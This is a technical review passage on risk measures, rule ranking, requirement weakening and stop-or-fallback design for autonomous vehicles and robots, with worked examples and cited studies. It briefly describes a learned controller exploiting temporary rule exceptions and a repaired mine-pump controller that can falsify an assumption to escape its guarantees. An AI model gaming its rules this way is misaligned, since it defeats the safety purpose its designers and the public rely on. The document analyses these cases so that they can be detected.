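- **Value at risk (VaR)** at level $\alpha$: the smallest number that $f$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$.
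- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level $\alpha$: the average of $f$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes.

In symbols, the last two are

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(f) = \min\{d : \Pr(f \le d) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min_{b}\Big(b + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(f-b,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

Wongpiromsarn gives an example in which the ranking of two plans reverses once the probability of a collision is counted. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The violation of the collision rule is the square of the car's speed at impact. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out and is hit, for a violation of 225. If it slows at 1 metre per second squared, the violation in a collision would be only 175. But some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross, so the chance of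 a collision rises to 1%.

| Risk measure | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| VaR at 0.995 | 0 | 175 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 22.5 | 175 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 225 | 175 |

Keeping speed has the lower expected violation, but slowing has the lower CVaR at 0.999. At that level, CVaR averages over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which are all collisions under either plan, so only the impact speed matters. The plans' ranking by CVaR reverses at a level of about 0.9987.

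Here a higher level favours the plan that hits ten times as many people at a slightly lower speed, even though a higher level sounds more cautious. VaR has a different weakness, because at 0.995 it assigns zero risk to the plan to keep speed, however fast the impact.

### A risk measure and a threshold for each rule

In a risk-aware rulebook, the designer gives each rule $i$ a risk measure $\rho_i$ and a threshold for acceptable risk. The risk of plan $\pi$ under that rule is $q_i(\pi) = \rho_i(r_i^\pi)$, where the random variable $r_i^\pi$ is how much the plan violates the rule. The controller compares plans only by how far their risk exceeds the threshold. A regulator could write an ordinary rulebook for judging completed drives, and a manufacturer could add the risk measures and thresholds for planning.

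The theory requires only that a plan with larger violations in every scenario never counts as less risky, and all four measures meet this condition. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes a stricter standard, coherence, which also requires that the risk of two hazards together is at most the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets this standard. VaR doesn't, because two independent hazards that each have a 0.8% chance of causing harm both have a VaR of zero at the 0.99 level, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 1.6%, so their combined VaR is positive.

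The car in the pedestrian example has two more options, and neither can hit anyone. It can brake hard to a stop, or it can keep its speed and move 1 metre out of its lane. Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second, above traffic flow and comfort. The best of the four plans depends on the settings for the collision rule:

- With VaR at 0.999 and a threshold of zero, the car keeps its speed, because a 0.1% chance of a collision counts as no risk.
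- With VaR at any higher level and a threshold of zero, the car stops, unless the lane-keeping threshold lets it move out by 1 metre.
- With the worst case and a threshold of 175, the car slows gently, provided that leaving the lane by 1 metre is not acceptable.

Under the last setting, hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h is acceptable. The first setting looks reasonable for one group of pedestrians, but a car that passes 1,000 such groups has a 63% chance of hitting someone. This is an example of Huemer's paradox. A designer therefore can't choose a threshold for a single manoeuvre without knowing how often the car will repeat it.

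### Searching boxes of plans

In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published an algorithm that looks for the best plan under a risk-aware rulebook. It describes each plan by a short list of numbers, such as the positions of a few points that shape the car's path. It doesn't need a formula for the risk $q_i(\pi)$, only a way to calculate it for a given plan, for example by simulation. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L_i$ for each rule, which limits how quickly the risk can change from one plan to another:

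$$|q_i(\pi) - q_i(\pi')| \le L_i\,\|\pi - \pi'\|.$$

Calculating the risk of one plan therefore bounds the risk of every plan nearby. If every plan in a box is within distance $r$ of the box's centre $c$, then every plan's risk lies between $q_i(c) - L_i r$ and $q_i(c) + L_i r$.

Suppose a plan is a single number, the car's sideways position, and the braking it forces on the car behind changes by at most 2 metres per second squared per metre. If a box is 1 metre wide and the plan at its centre has a braking risk of 4, every plan in the box has a risk between 3 and 5. Every plan in the box therefore exceeds a threshold of 2.75 by at least 0.25. If the algorithm has already found a plan that exceeds the threshold by only 0.2, it can discard the whole box.

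The algorithm starts with one box, or a few, that cover all the plans, and takes the rules in order of priority. For each rule, it does the following:

1. It calculates bounds for every box and notes the lowest excess among the plans it has evaluated.
2. It discards every box whose lower bound is above that excess. Once it has found a plan within the threshold, it also stops splitting boxes that lie entirely within the threshold.
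3. It halves the widest remaining box along its longest side, evaluates the centres of the two halves, and repeats from step 2 until its time runs out or no box needs splitting.
4. It moves to the next rule, keeping only plans whose excess on this rule is no higher than the best it found.

When the algorithm stops, it returns a plan, along with an optimality gap for each rule. The gap is the lowest excess it found minus the lowest excess its bounds allow. If the best plan has an excess of 0.2 and the bounds rule out anything below 0.15, the gap is 0.05. Wongpiromsarn proves that the gaps are valid whenever the algorithm stops, and that each shrinks to zero with more computing time if the algorithm samples enough plans.

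Each gap compares the returned plan only with the plans that remained after the earlier rules, and these may not include the best one. For example, a strict ranking puts a plan with excesses of (3.005, 100) ahead of one with (3.006, 2). If the algorithm has found only the second plan when its time for the top rule runs out, it keeps every plan with a top excess of up to 3.006, which includes both. The second rule then eliminates the first plan, contrary to the paper's statement that the remaining set always contains the exactly optimal plans. The gap on the top rule still shows that the car may have lost 0.001 or more. How much the car gives up on an important rule can therefore depend on how much computing time it had.

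### The two experiments

The synthetic benchmark has one rule, each plan is a pair of numbers, and the lowest possible risk is known to be zero. Wongpiromsarn ran 900 steps each of the new algorithm, two versions of a standard method that always splits the most promising box, and a search over a 30-by-30 grid. The new algorithm reached the same gap as the better version of the standard method but discarded unpromising regions much faster. This speed matters when later rules are used to choose among the remaining plans, although a benchmark with one rule can't test that. The grid search found a comparably good plan but couldn't certify it.

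The second experiment is the highway merge from the section on strict rankings. Each plan consists of eight numbers, which set four points on a curve. The simulation tests every plan on the same 200 scenarios, drawn in advance. In each scenario, the driver behind has a 45% chance of reacting promptly, a 25% chance of reacting late, a 20% chance of reacting weakly and a 10% chance of not reacting at all.

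| Rule, most important first | Risk measure | Threshold | Excess at start | Excess at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (depth of overlap) | CVaR, worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the car behind | CVaR, worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shortfall from a 3-second gap | CVaR, worst 10% | 2 s | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | none, since it is certain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm brought the braking risk within its threshold after 0.66 milliseconds and found its final plan within 22 milliseconds. It ran for 50.3 milliseconds on average, against a budget of 50, and made about 370 risk evaluations. But these times leave out the evaluations, each of which can require 200 simulated merges, so the experiment doesn't show that a car could replan 20 times a second. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice. There is also no final figure for how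 far the plan's comfort is from the best possible, so a much more comfortable plan may exist.

A car that crashes in one of every 200 merges could still meet the collision threshold. The worst 5% of 200 scenarios is ten scenarios, so a plan that causes a 15-centimetre overlap in one of them and none in the others has a CVaR of exactly 0.015 metres, which is within the threshold.

### What the certificates assume

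The gaps are valid only if the Lipschitz constants are large enough. Wongpiromsarn estimated the constants for the merge by measuring how steeply the risk changed between random pairs of plans and multiplying the steepest slope by a safety factor. But *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that a partial sample can't give an upper bound, because the steepest slope may lie between untested plans. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) warns that a similar algorithm can discard nearly optimal points if its constant is too small. The merging certificates therefore depend on estimated constants that may be large enough but aren't guaranteed to be.

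For some sensible rules, no constant bounds how fast the score can change with position. If a rule is scored by squared impact speed, a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian scores 0, but the score may jump to 225 if the car is a centimetre closer. The merging test avoids this jump by scoring the depth of the overlap, which changes gradually but is a worse measure of harm.

The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of values in a plan. For a plan with eight values, halving every side of a box once takes 255 splits and 510 new evaluations, more than the merging run made in total. With 20 values, it would take about a million splits. The algorithm can't search the weights of a neural network, which may number in the millions. Wongpiromsarn suggests another use, which is more practical for learned controllers. Several planners, some of them learned, each propose a trajectory, and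 the risk-aware rulebook compares these few candidates.

### Overconfident predictions

Even an exact search can rank plans wrongly if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a learned prediction system underestimates every chance of a pedestrian stepping out by a factor of ten. The CVaR at 0.999 of keeping speed falls from 225 to 22.5, while that of slowing stays at 175, so the ranking switches back to favor keeping speed. With a threshold of 30, keeping speed would have no excess risk, and traffic flow and comfort would decide the choice. Overconfidence can in effect remove the top rule from the ranking, and the output would not show that this had happened.

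Simulating too few scenarios can also miss a rare danger. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 scenarios, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including no such case. Wongpiromsarn acknowledges that the gaps don't yet account for errors from sampling or from a neural network used in place of the simulation.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested miscalibration directly. They sent a simulated robot down a corridor full of pedestrians and made it overconfident or underconfident about its own position and about where people would walk. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

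| Prediction of people | Own position | Average predicted collision risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

When its predictions were overconfident, the robot was in collision at least 50 times as often as it predicted. Assuming more uncertainty everywhere as a precaution backfired. When the robot was underconfident about everything, its predicted risk fell by half, it sped up, and it reached the goal less often than when it was underconfident only about people. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. If a pedestrian could be anywhere in 10 square metres, the chance that they are in any given square metre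 is 10%. If they could be anywhere in 1,000 square metres, it is 0.1%, so every path looks safe.

Better calibration seems to help more than extra caution. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trained predictors to report their uncertainty more accurately and tested them with a planner on recorded pedestrian scenes. Large improvements in calibration led to more successful plans, though with moderately longer routes and travel times. Small improvements made no noticeable difference. Predicting more accurately where people would go did not necessarily lead to better plans.

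## How can a requirement be weakened and later restored?

When a car can't keep a rule, its designers can let it drop the rule, weaken the rule until the car can keep it, or leave the rule in force and make the violation as small as possible. Suppose the rule is "always stay in the lane", and passing a broken-down vehicle takes 6 seconds at 1.2 metres over the line:

| Response | Rule while passing | What the log shows |
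|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule | none about the lane | nothing |
| Weaken it | never leave the lane for more than 8 seconds | the car kept its rule |
| Keep it and minimise the violation | always stay in the lane | a violation of 1.2 metres for 6 seconds |

If the rule stays in force, the car has a reason to return as soon as it can. Under the weakened rule, a car that stays out for 8 seconds complies as fully as one that returns after 6. If the car has dropped the rule, it needn't return at all. Dropping and weakening also change the rule, so something has to restore it afterwards.

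### Dropping rules in linear temporal logic

Much of the work on dropping rules uses linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL. LTL also has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it applies them to true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is in room A". A plan either keeps an LTL rule or breaks it, with no degrees in between.

In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues give each rule a reward and look for the plan with the largest total reward. Giving rule $i$ of $n$ a reward of $2^{n-i}$ ranks the rules strictly, because each rule is then worth more than all the less important ones together. With three rules, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1.

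Tůmová and colleagues need only one search, whereas trying every set of rules separately could take up to $2^n$. They translate each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that checks a plan against the rule step by step. They then join the automata so that a plan may skip any rule but earns rewards only for the rules it keeps. They combine the result with a map of the robot's possible moves and search for the highest-reward loop that the robot can reach and repeat forever. The combined graph can still grow exponentially with the total length of the rules.

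In one example, two drones and a ground vehicle must rescue three captured units from enemy territory. Each rescue earns 10 points and each vehicle that returns safely earns 1, so saving all three vehicles can't outweigh a rescue. No plan can rescue all three units, and any plan that rescues two loses at least one vehicle. The best plan sacrifices one drone to rescue two units.

This method gives no reward for partial compliance. A car that briefly leaves its lane loses the whole reward for "always stay in the lane" and gains nothing by returning. The method also assumes that every move has one known result, so it cannot account for other drivers.

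Alur, Kanade and Weiss had already considered an unpredictable environment in *Ranking Automata and Games for Prioritized Requirements* (2008). They rank a system's possible runs instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a simple version, the designer numbers the system's states, and a run's rank is the highest number among the states it keeps returning to. The controller aims for the best rank it can guarantee whatever the environment does.

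*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) combines a hard requirement with soft rules of the form "always $\varphi$". A requirement is realizable if some controller can keep it whatever the environment does. The paper's method builds a controller that always keeps the hard requirement and satisfies the soft rules as well as possible. For each soft rule, it ranks four outcomes from best to worst: $\varphi$ holds all the time, holds permanently from some moment on, holds again and again, or does none of these. A car that leaves its lane once and then returns for good therefore scores better than one that keeps leaving and returning.

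Designers can also keep LTL rules in force and penalise each violation, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls minimum-violation synthesis. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) counts violations when an adversary can make a rule such as "never hit an obstacle" impossible to keep. The controller first maximises its chance of completing the main task, then minimises the expected number of violations per completed cycle. Because the task comes first, a policy with a 99.1% chance of completing it and one collision per cycle would beat a policy with a 99.0% chance and no collisions.

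### Weakening a rule instead of dropping it

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses a mine pump to show how much a system can lose by dropping a rule. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. When they do, the pump can't follow both rules.

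If the designers drop the water rule, the controller never turns the pump on, even when there is no methane. If they drop the methane rule, it runs the pump all the time. They could instead weaken the water rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane", which changes the pump's behaviour only when the two rules conflict. The original rule automatically applies again as soon as the methane clears.

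A designer can also weaken an STL rule by changing its numbers. The car in the section on measuring violations has gaps to the nearest obstacle of 4, 3, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6 metres at seconds 0 to 5. It breaks the rule "always keep at least 2 metres", but would keep it if the threshold were 1.5 metres. It also breaks the rule "reach a gap of 5 metres between seconds 2 and 4", because its largest gap in that window is 4 metres. It would keep this rule if the designer lowered the threshold to 4 metres or extended the window to second 5.

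A designer can weaken an "eventually" rule by lengthening its time window, which gives the controller more chances to succeed, and an "always" rule by shortening the window. Changing the timing makes sense for a robot that must pick up an object from a fixed place, because relaxing the distance instead could let it stop 30 centimetres short, which would be useless. It makes less sense for a rule that sets a minimum distance from people, because they need protection the whole time.

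Buyukkocak and Aksaray keep the thresholds fixed and loosen only the time windows. They give each task a relaxation score that ranges from 0 if the robot completes it on time to 1 if the robot drops it. For an "eventually" task, the score is how early or late the robot is, divided by the largest deviation the designer allows. For an "always" task with full tolerance, the score is the share of the window that the robot gives up. The score for several tasks is the average of their individual scores.

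In one test, a simulated robot could not complete three tasks on time. With the largest allowed deviation equal to the length of the window, the planner changed the windows as follows:

| Task | Original window (seconds) | Relaxed window (seconds) | Relaxation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit region A | 32–42 | 28–42 | 4/11 |
| Stay in region C | 47–67 | 53–67 | 6/21 |
| Visit region B | 77–87 | 77–89 | 2/11 |

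The average score is about 0.28, compared with about 0.46 for two plans that maximised time robustness. Those plans also took 633 and 1,119 seconds to compute. The new method took 39 seconds, which is still too slow for replanning while moving.

Sometimes dropping one task is better than delaying all of them. In another test, the planner dropped the first of three tasks and completed the other two on time. The plan that maximised time robustness was meant to limit the delay on the first task, but it missed all three windows.

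But the average treats all tasks as equally important, so dropping a safety rule counts no more than dropping an errand. The score can also exaggerate a short lapse, because the remaining part of an "always" window must be unbroken. If a rule covers steps 0 to 60, a one-step lapse at step 60 scores 1/61, but one at step 20 scores 21/61 because the window then has to start at step 21. With a lapse at step 30, neither remaining part covers half the window, so the method treats the whole rule as dropped.

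### When an assumption turns out to be false

Some tools generate a controller automatically from assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. Georgescu and colleagues work with GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1"), a common format for such specifications. Such a tool proves that if the environment meets every assumption, the system will keep every guarantee.

A conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false. So once one assumption fails, the proof no longer covers any of the guarantees, even those unrelated to the failure. The controller may still behave sensibly, but its specification no longer requires it to.

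Their main example is an arbiter, which decides which of two devices may use a shared data bus on a chip. It has four guarantees:

1. If device 1 requests access, it eventually gets it.
2. If device 2 requests access, it eventually gets it.
3. Neither device gets access while the bus is locked.
4. The two devices never have access at the same time.

The designers also assume that the bus is never locked. They need some assumption like this because, if the bus were locked permanently, granting requests would break the third guarantee.

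When the bus then locks, a repair method that Buckworth and co-authors published in 2023 removes both the assumption and the third guarantee. The new controller ignores the lock and may grant access during it. Georgescu and colleagues point out that the designers could instead assume that every lock eventually ends. The controller can then wait for each lock to end and serve the devices in turn, which keeps all four guarantees.

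It is hard to know how far to weaken an assumption after a single failure. Georgescu and colleagues prefer the strongest assumptions that fit what the system has observed, because a weakening based on too little evidence may force the system to give up guarantees after the next unexpected event. Their algorithm's repair for the arbiter therefore also assumes that the bus locks only when neither device is requesting or using it, as in the one lock observed so far. But if the bus locks during a request, the new assumption fails and the guarantees lapse again until the next repair.

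### How well repairs preserve the guarantees

Georgescu and colleagues compared dropping with weakening in five case studies. The last column counts the specifications that the weakening algorithm explored:

| Case | What broke an assumption | After dropping | After weakening | Explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | the bus locked | no longer has to deny access during a lock | keeps all guarantees | 831 |
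| Lift | passengers pressed all three buttons | keeps all guarantees | keeps all guarantees | 21 |
| Mine pump | high water and methane together | loses the water rule or the methane rule | loosens the methane rule | 4,571 |
| Traffic light, one road | a car stayed put on green | no longer has to keep clearing the road | keeps all guarantees | 12 |
| Traffic lights, two roads | waiting cars left on red | keeps all guarantees | keeps all guarantees | 21 |

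The paper's summary lists the mine pump among the cases that keep every guarantee, but its appendix gives a weaker methane rule. After detecting methane, the controller must turn the pump off at the next step unless methane and high water are both present at that step. The repair also assumes that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is on. The controller can make this assumption false by turning the pump on when both are present, which releases it from its later guarantees. A repair can pass the formal check and still permit the explosion that the original rule was meant to prevent.

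Logic can't determine whether losing the water rule is worse than losing the methane rule. When two repairs preserve different guarantees and neither set of guarantees is stronger, Georgescu and colleagues keep both repairs and leave the choice to someone who knows what the rules are for. They consider their search too slow to run during operation, so engineers would have to predict likely failures and compute the repairs in advance.

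### Deciding when to loosen and when to tighten

Georgescu and colleagues compute repairs that only loosen a specification. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) uses one method for both loosening and tightening. For each requirement, the designer writes an optimal version and a minimal version, the weakest that is still acceptable. The system can use any version between the two.

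One test of this approach uses a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When visibility drops below 20 metres, the vehicle must get within 10 metres of the pipeline in 5 seconds under the optimal version of the requirement, or 15 seconds under the minimal version. Its thrusters must provide more than 100 newtons under the optimal version, or more than 50 under the minimal one.

In theory, the system should loosen a requirement when the environment could prevent the system from complying, whatever it did. It should try to tighten the requirement when it can comply whatever the environment does. Checking these conditions continuously would take too much computing time, so the system watches for specific events, such as a thruster failure or an improvement in visibility. The designer lists these events in advance, along with the requirements that may change. The method has no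 ranking for deciding which requirement should give way to another.

After an event, a solver chooses the requirement's new numbers and a sequence of actions together. It looks for the smallest weakening when conditions get worse and the largest strengthening when they improve, measuring both by the difference in robustness. Suppose thrust must be at least 100 newtons but drops from 110 to 80. The requirement's robustness is then −20. Lowering the limit to 70 newtons would raise the robustness to +10, a weakening of 30. The solver would instead choose a limit just below 80 newtons, which is also enough and is a weakening of only slightly more than 20.

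Chu and colleagues ran 100 random scenarios and compared their method with TOMASys, an existing framework that responds to each problem with a fixed action. Their method let the vehicle inspect an average of 86 metres of pipeline, compared with 50 metres for TOMASys, though its results varied more. It added an average of 0.35 seconds of computing time to each control cycle, which fits within the vehicle's 0.5-second cycle but leaves little time for more complicated requirements. The solver failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles.

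The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the requirements. The new method also predicts the results of different actions, while TOMASys dives a fixed distance when it loses sight of the pipeline. A version that planned ahead but kept the requirements fixed would have separated the two effects.

Chu and colleagues say that their method isn't well suited to safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, because these usually aren't negotiable. A designer could still use it for lower-ranked rules, such as lane keeping or speed, while another component enforces the rules that must not change.

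### Keeping exceptions temporary

A system that changes its own rules may switch back and forth. If visibility hovers around 20 metres, the underwater vehicle could loosen and tighten its deadline several times within a few seconds. Engineers often prevent this with hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for the two changes. For example, the vehicle could loosen the deadline below 20 metres of visibility and tighten it only above 25. Chu and colleagues don't report how often their vehicle switched.

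Tightening a rule too early can immediately put a system in violation. Suppose the vehicle lost sight of the pipeline 8 seconds ago and has a 15-second deadline for finding it again. If the 5-second deadline is restored now, the vehicle is already 3 seconds late. Chu and colleagues' method reduces this risk because it tightens a requirement only if the predicted trajectory satisfies the new version.

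A rule may also stay weakened because the system never detects that conditions have improved. One safeguard is to let every exception expire after a set time unless the system confirms that it is still necessary. If the system still cannot follow the original rule when the exception expires, it needs another option, such as stopping.

Repeated small reductions can also add up. If a car may reduce its minimum gap by 10% each time it has trouble keeping that distance, seven reductions take the minimum gap from 2 metres to about 0.96. Chu and colleagues' method prevents this by keeping the minimal version of the requirement fixed, however often the current version changes. Georgescu and colleagues set no such limit, and in the worst case their algorithm can weaken every guarantee until nothing is left.

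Temporary exceptions are most likely to become normal when nobody can see how often the system uses them. A car that may leave its lane for up to 8 seconds can do so on every street without recording a violation. A learned controller might learn to exploit the exception, as in the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. Engineers can detect this by continuing to score every drive against the original rule as well as the weaker one. If the share of time a fleet's cars spend outside their lanes rises from 1% to 5%, the scores against the original rule will show the increase even if every car has complied with the weaker one.

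## When should the system fall back to stopping?

Stopping is the usual last resort for a road vehicle because braking to a standstill takes very little computing and engineers can check the manoeuvre beforehand. But a stationary car is still an obstacle that other people have to avoid. Designers therefore have to decide when the car should fall back to stopping, and whether stopping is its safest option.

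### The layers above the stop

In Halder and colleagues' layered framework, described in the first section, a fail-safe manoeuvre is the last resort. The car uses it only if the ordinary planner and the repair layer both fail and the minimum-violation plan isn't approved.

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a repair layer that works with any planner. A monitor finds the time-to-violation, the moment when the plan will first break a rule. The repair layer then looks for the time-to-comply, the last moment before the violation when the car can still change course and keep the rule. The car follows its original plan until then.

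Suppose a car is 45 metres from a stop line, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its plan would take it across without stopping. It would violate the stop rule in 2.25 seconds. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it can follow the plan for one more second and then brake. If the line were only 20 metres away, the car could not stop before it, so there would be no time-to-comply and the repair would fail.

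Repairing part of a plan takes less computing than replanning from scratch and keeps the car's behaviour more consistent for other drivers. To save time, Lin, Xing and colleagues consider only a few manoeuvres, such as full braking and full steering, and ignore plans that switch between different ways of complying. The repair may therefore fail even though a rule-keeping plan exists. This does little harm if a minimum-violation planner runs next, since it would also select a plan with no violations. It matters more if the car goes straight to the fail-safe manoeuvre, which they present as an alternative.

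They don't require approval for a plan that breaks rules, while Halder and colleagues do. Approval by a person is slow. A car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres if a supervisor needs 5 seconds to understand the scene. Germany's Road Traffic Act provides for a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a driverless vehicle and clear it to carry out manoeuvres. This suits a car that has already stopped behind a broken-down vehicle and needs to cross the line to pass it. In practice the last two layers then change places, because the car stops before it requests approval. On a motorway, waiting for approval could be the most dangerous part, so a moving car needs the automated check that Halder and colleagues also allow.

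### Checking the stop before the car needs it

A controller should find a fail-safe manoeuvre before its other options fail. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a method in which every plan has two parts. The first covers the time until the next planning step, and the second is a fail-safe manoeuvre that leads from there to a safe state. The car carries out the first part only if the whole plan passes the safety check. If it can't verify a new plan at the next step, it carries out the second part of the old one, so a car that starts with a verified plan always has a verified way to reach a safe state.

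For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that replans every 0.2 seconds covers 4 metres between steps. Suppose it needs 25 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it can continue for one more step because it will still have 26 metres left. At 26 metres, another step would leave only 22, so the check fails and the car brakes, stopping 1 metre short of the obstacle.

The designer must also choose how hard the fail-safe manoeuvre brakes. Braking at 4 metres per second squared instead of 8 is more comfortable, but the car then needs 50 metres to stop, so many more plans fail the check and the car falls back more often.

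*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the same idea to a car whose software combines several behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids every place other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions.

A car can avoid some stops by preparing for more than one future. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two planners in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, using the example of a motorway where another car may cut in. A reactive planner carries on until it detects the cut-in, then makes a conservative stop. A proactive planner prepares a response for each possibility, starts along a path that suits both, and commits to one only when it has to. They find that designers increasingly use proactive planning for other drivers' behaviour, but still handle the car's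 own faults mostly with reactive fallbacks.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this kind of switch to whole controllers. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. If the complex controller proposes action $u_L$ in state $x$, the monitor applies

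$$u = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if } f(x, u_L, w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W,\\ \pi_s(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ gives the state one control step later, $W$ contains the disturbances the engineers allow for, and $\pi_s$ is the simple controller. The condition applies to the next state because the simple controller can't help once the machine has left $S$.

Suppose the simple controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the control step is 0.1 seconds, and a car at 20 metres per second is 27.2 metres from a wall. If the learned controller proposes holding its speed, the car would have 25.2 metres left after that step and need 25 to stop, so the monitor accepts. If it proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car would have about 25.2 metres left but need 25.5, so the monitor hands control to the simple controller, which brakes.

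Zheng and colleagues distinguish a safety filter, which preserves the task, from a fail-safe supervisor, which ends it. A filter would have changed the acceleration slightly and let the car continue.

Like a safety filter, a Simplex monitor works with any controller, including a neural network. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested a similar safety layer in urban scenarios recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that didn't account for other road users. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the layer brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies in the simulations and didn't make it drive worse the rest of the time.

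A monitor can also make software updates easier. Engineers normally have to verify a car's software again after each update, which is a lot of work for a planner that changes often. In *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which uses a race car as its example, the monitor meets ASIL D, the car industry's highest integrity level, so the planner it checks doesn't have to.

The guarantee depends on $S$ and $W$ being right. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 25 will switch too late. What the guarantee covers also depends on how "safe" is defined. Pek and colleagues guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Their guarantee still holds if a driver who is following too closely hits the braking car from behind.

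### An aviation case

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot. Its developers ranked three requirements, with the most important first: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

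A collision avoidance system can reasonably rank avoiding collisions last, because a system that pulls up without good reason can cause an accident, and pilots who often have to fight it will want to switch it off. This ranking implies that the system should stay passive when it can't rely on its data, even if it then misses a real danger.

The second requirement determines when the system acts. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height if it spends a second rolling upright, and roughly another 135 in a 5 g pull-up. The system could therefore wait until the aircraft is a little over 235 metres above the ground. Acting two seconds earlier would add a 200-metre margin but would also interrupt many low passes that the pilot had under control.

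This order works because a trained pilot is still in charge when the system does nothing. A driverless car has no such backup, so it has to apply "do no harm" to stopping itself.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition?

A minimal risk condition is the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip, and a minimal risk manoeuvre is the manoeuvre that takes it there. German law defines the condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. "Minimal" is relative to what the vehicle can still reach, so a vehicle that could have stopped in a lay-by may have to stop in the middle lane if its steering fails.

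When countries adopted UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping in 2020, it only required the car to slow to a stop within its lane with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The regulation then applied only up to 60 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes about 35 metres, and in a traffic jam the cars behind are slow too. Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. From 130 km/h, the same braking takes about 160 metres and 9 seconds, and it leaves the car stationary in fast traffic.

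A Chinese draft standard appears to ask for more. According to the motoring column 汽车显微镜 (2026), in *根据自动驾驶新国标，当系统出现故障时，必须执行的“最小风险策略”包含哪些步骤*, the draft sets out four steps:

1. Slow down gradually, without sudden braking.
2. Turn on the hazard lights.
3. Move to the emergency lane, the shoulder or the rightmost lane when this is safe.
4. Stop, and lock the automated driving system until a person resets it.

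If traffic prevents the lane change, the car should stop as far to the right of its own lane as it can. The column adds that a car without a human driver must not rely on remote takeover as its main response. The column is an unofficial summary, and the final standard may differ. The lock, which keeps the car stopped until someone resets it, makes sense after a fault because a faulty system shouldn't restart itself. But it also prevents a car that has stopped in an ambulance's path from moving aside.

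### When standing still is the riskier choice

Suppose a car stops at night in an unlit motorway lane. A lorry approaches at 29 metres per second (65 mph), and its driver recognises the stationary car from 100 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry needs about 128 metres to stop, so it hits the car at roughly 17 metres per second (37 mph). If the car had instead continued at 10 metres per second towards the next exit, the same reaction and braking would have slowed the lorry to the car's speed with about 35 metres to spare. A car whose sensors and steering still work may therefore be safer moving slowly than standing still.

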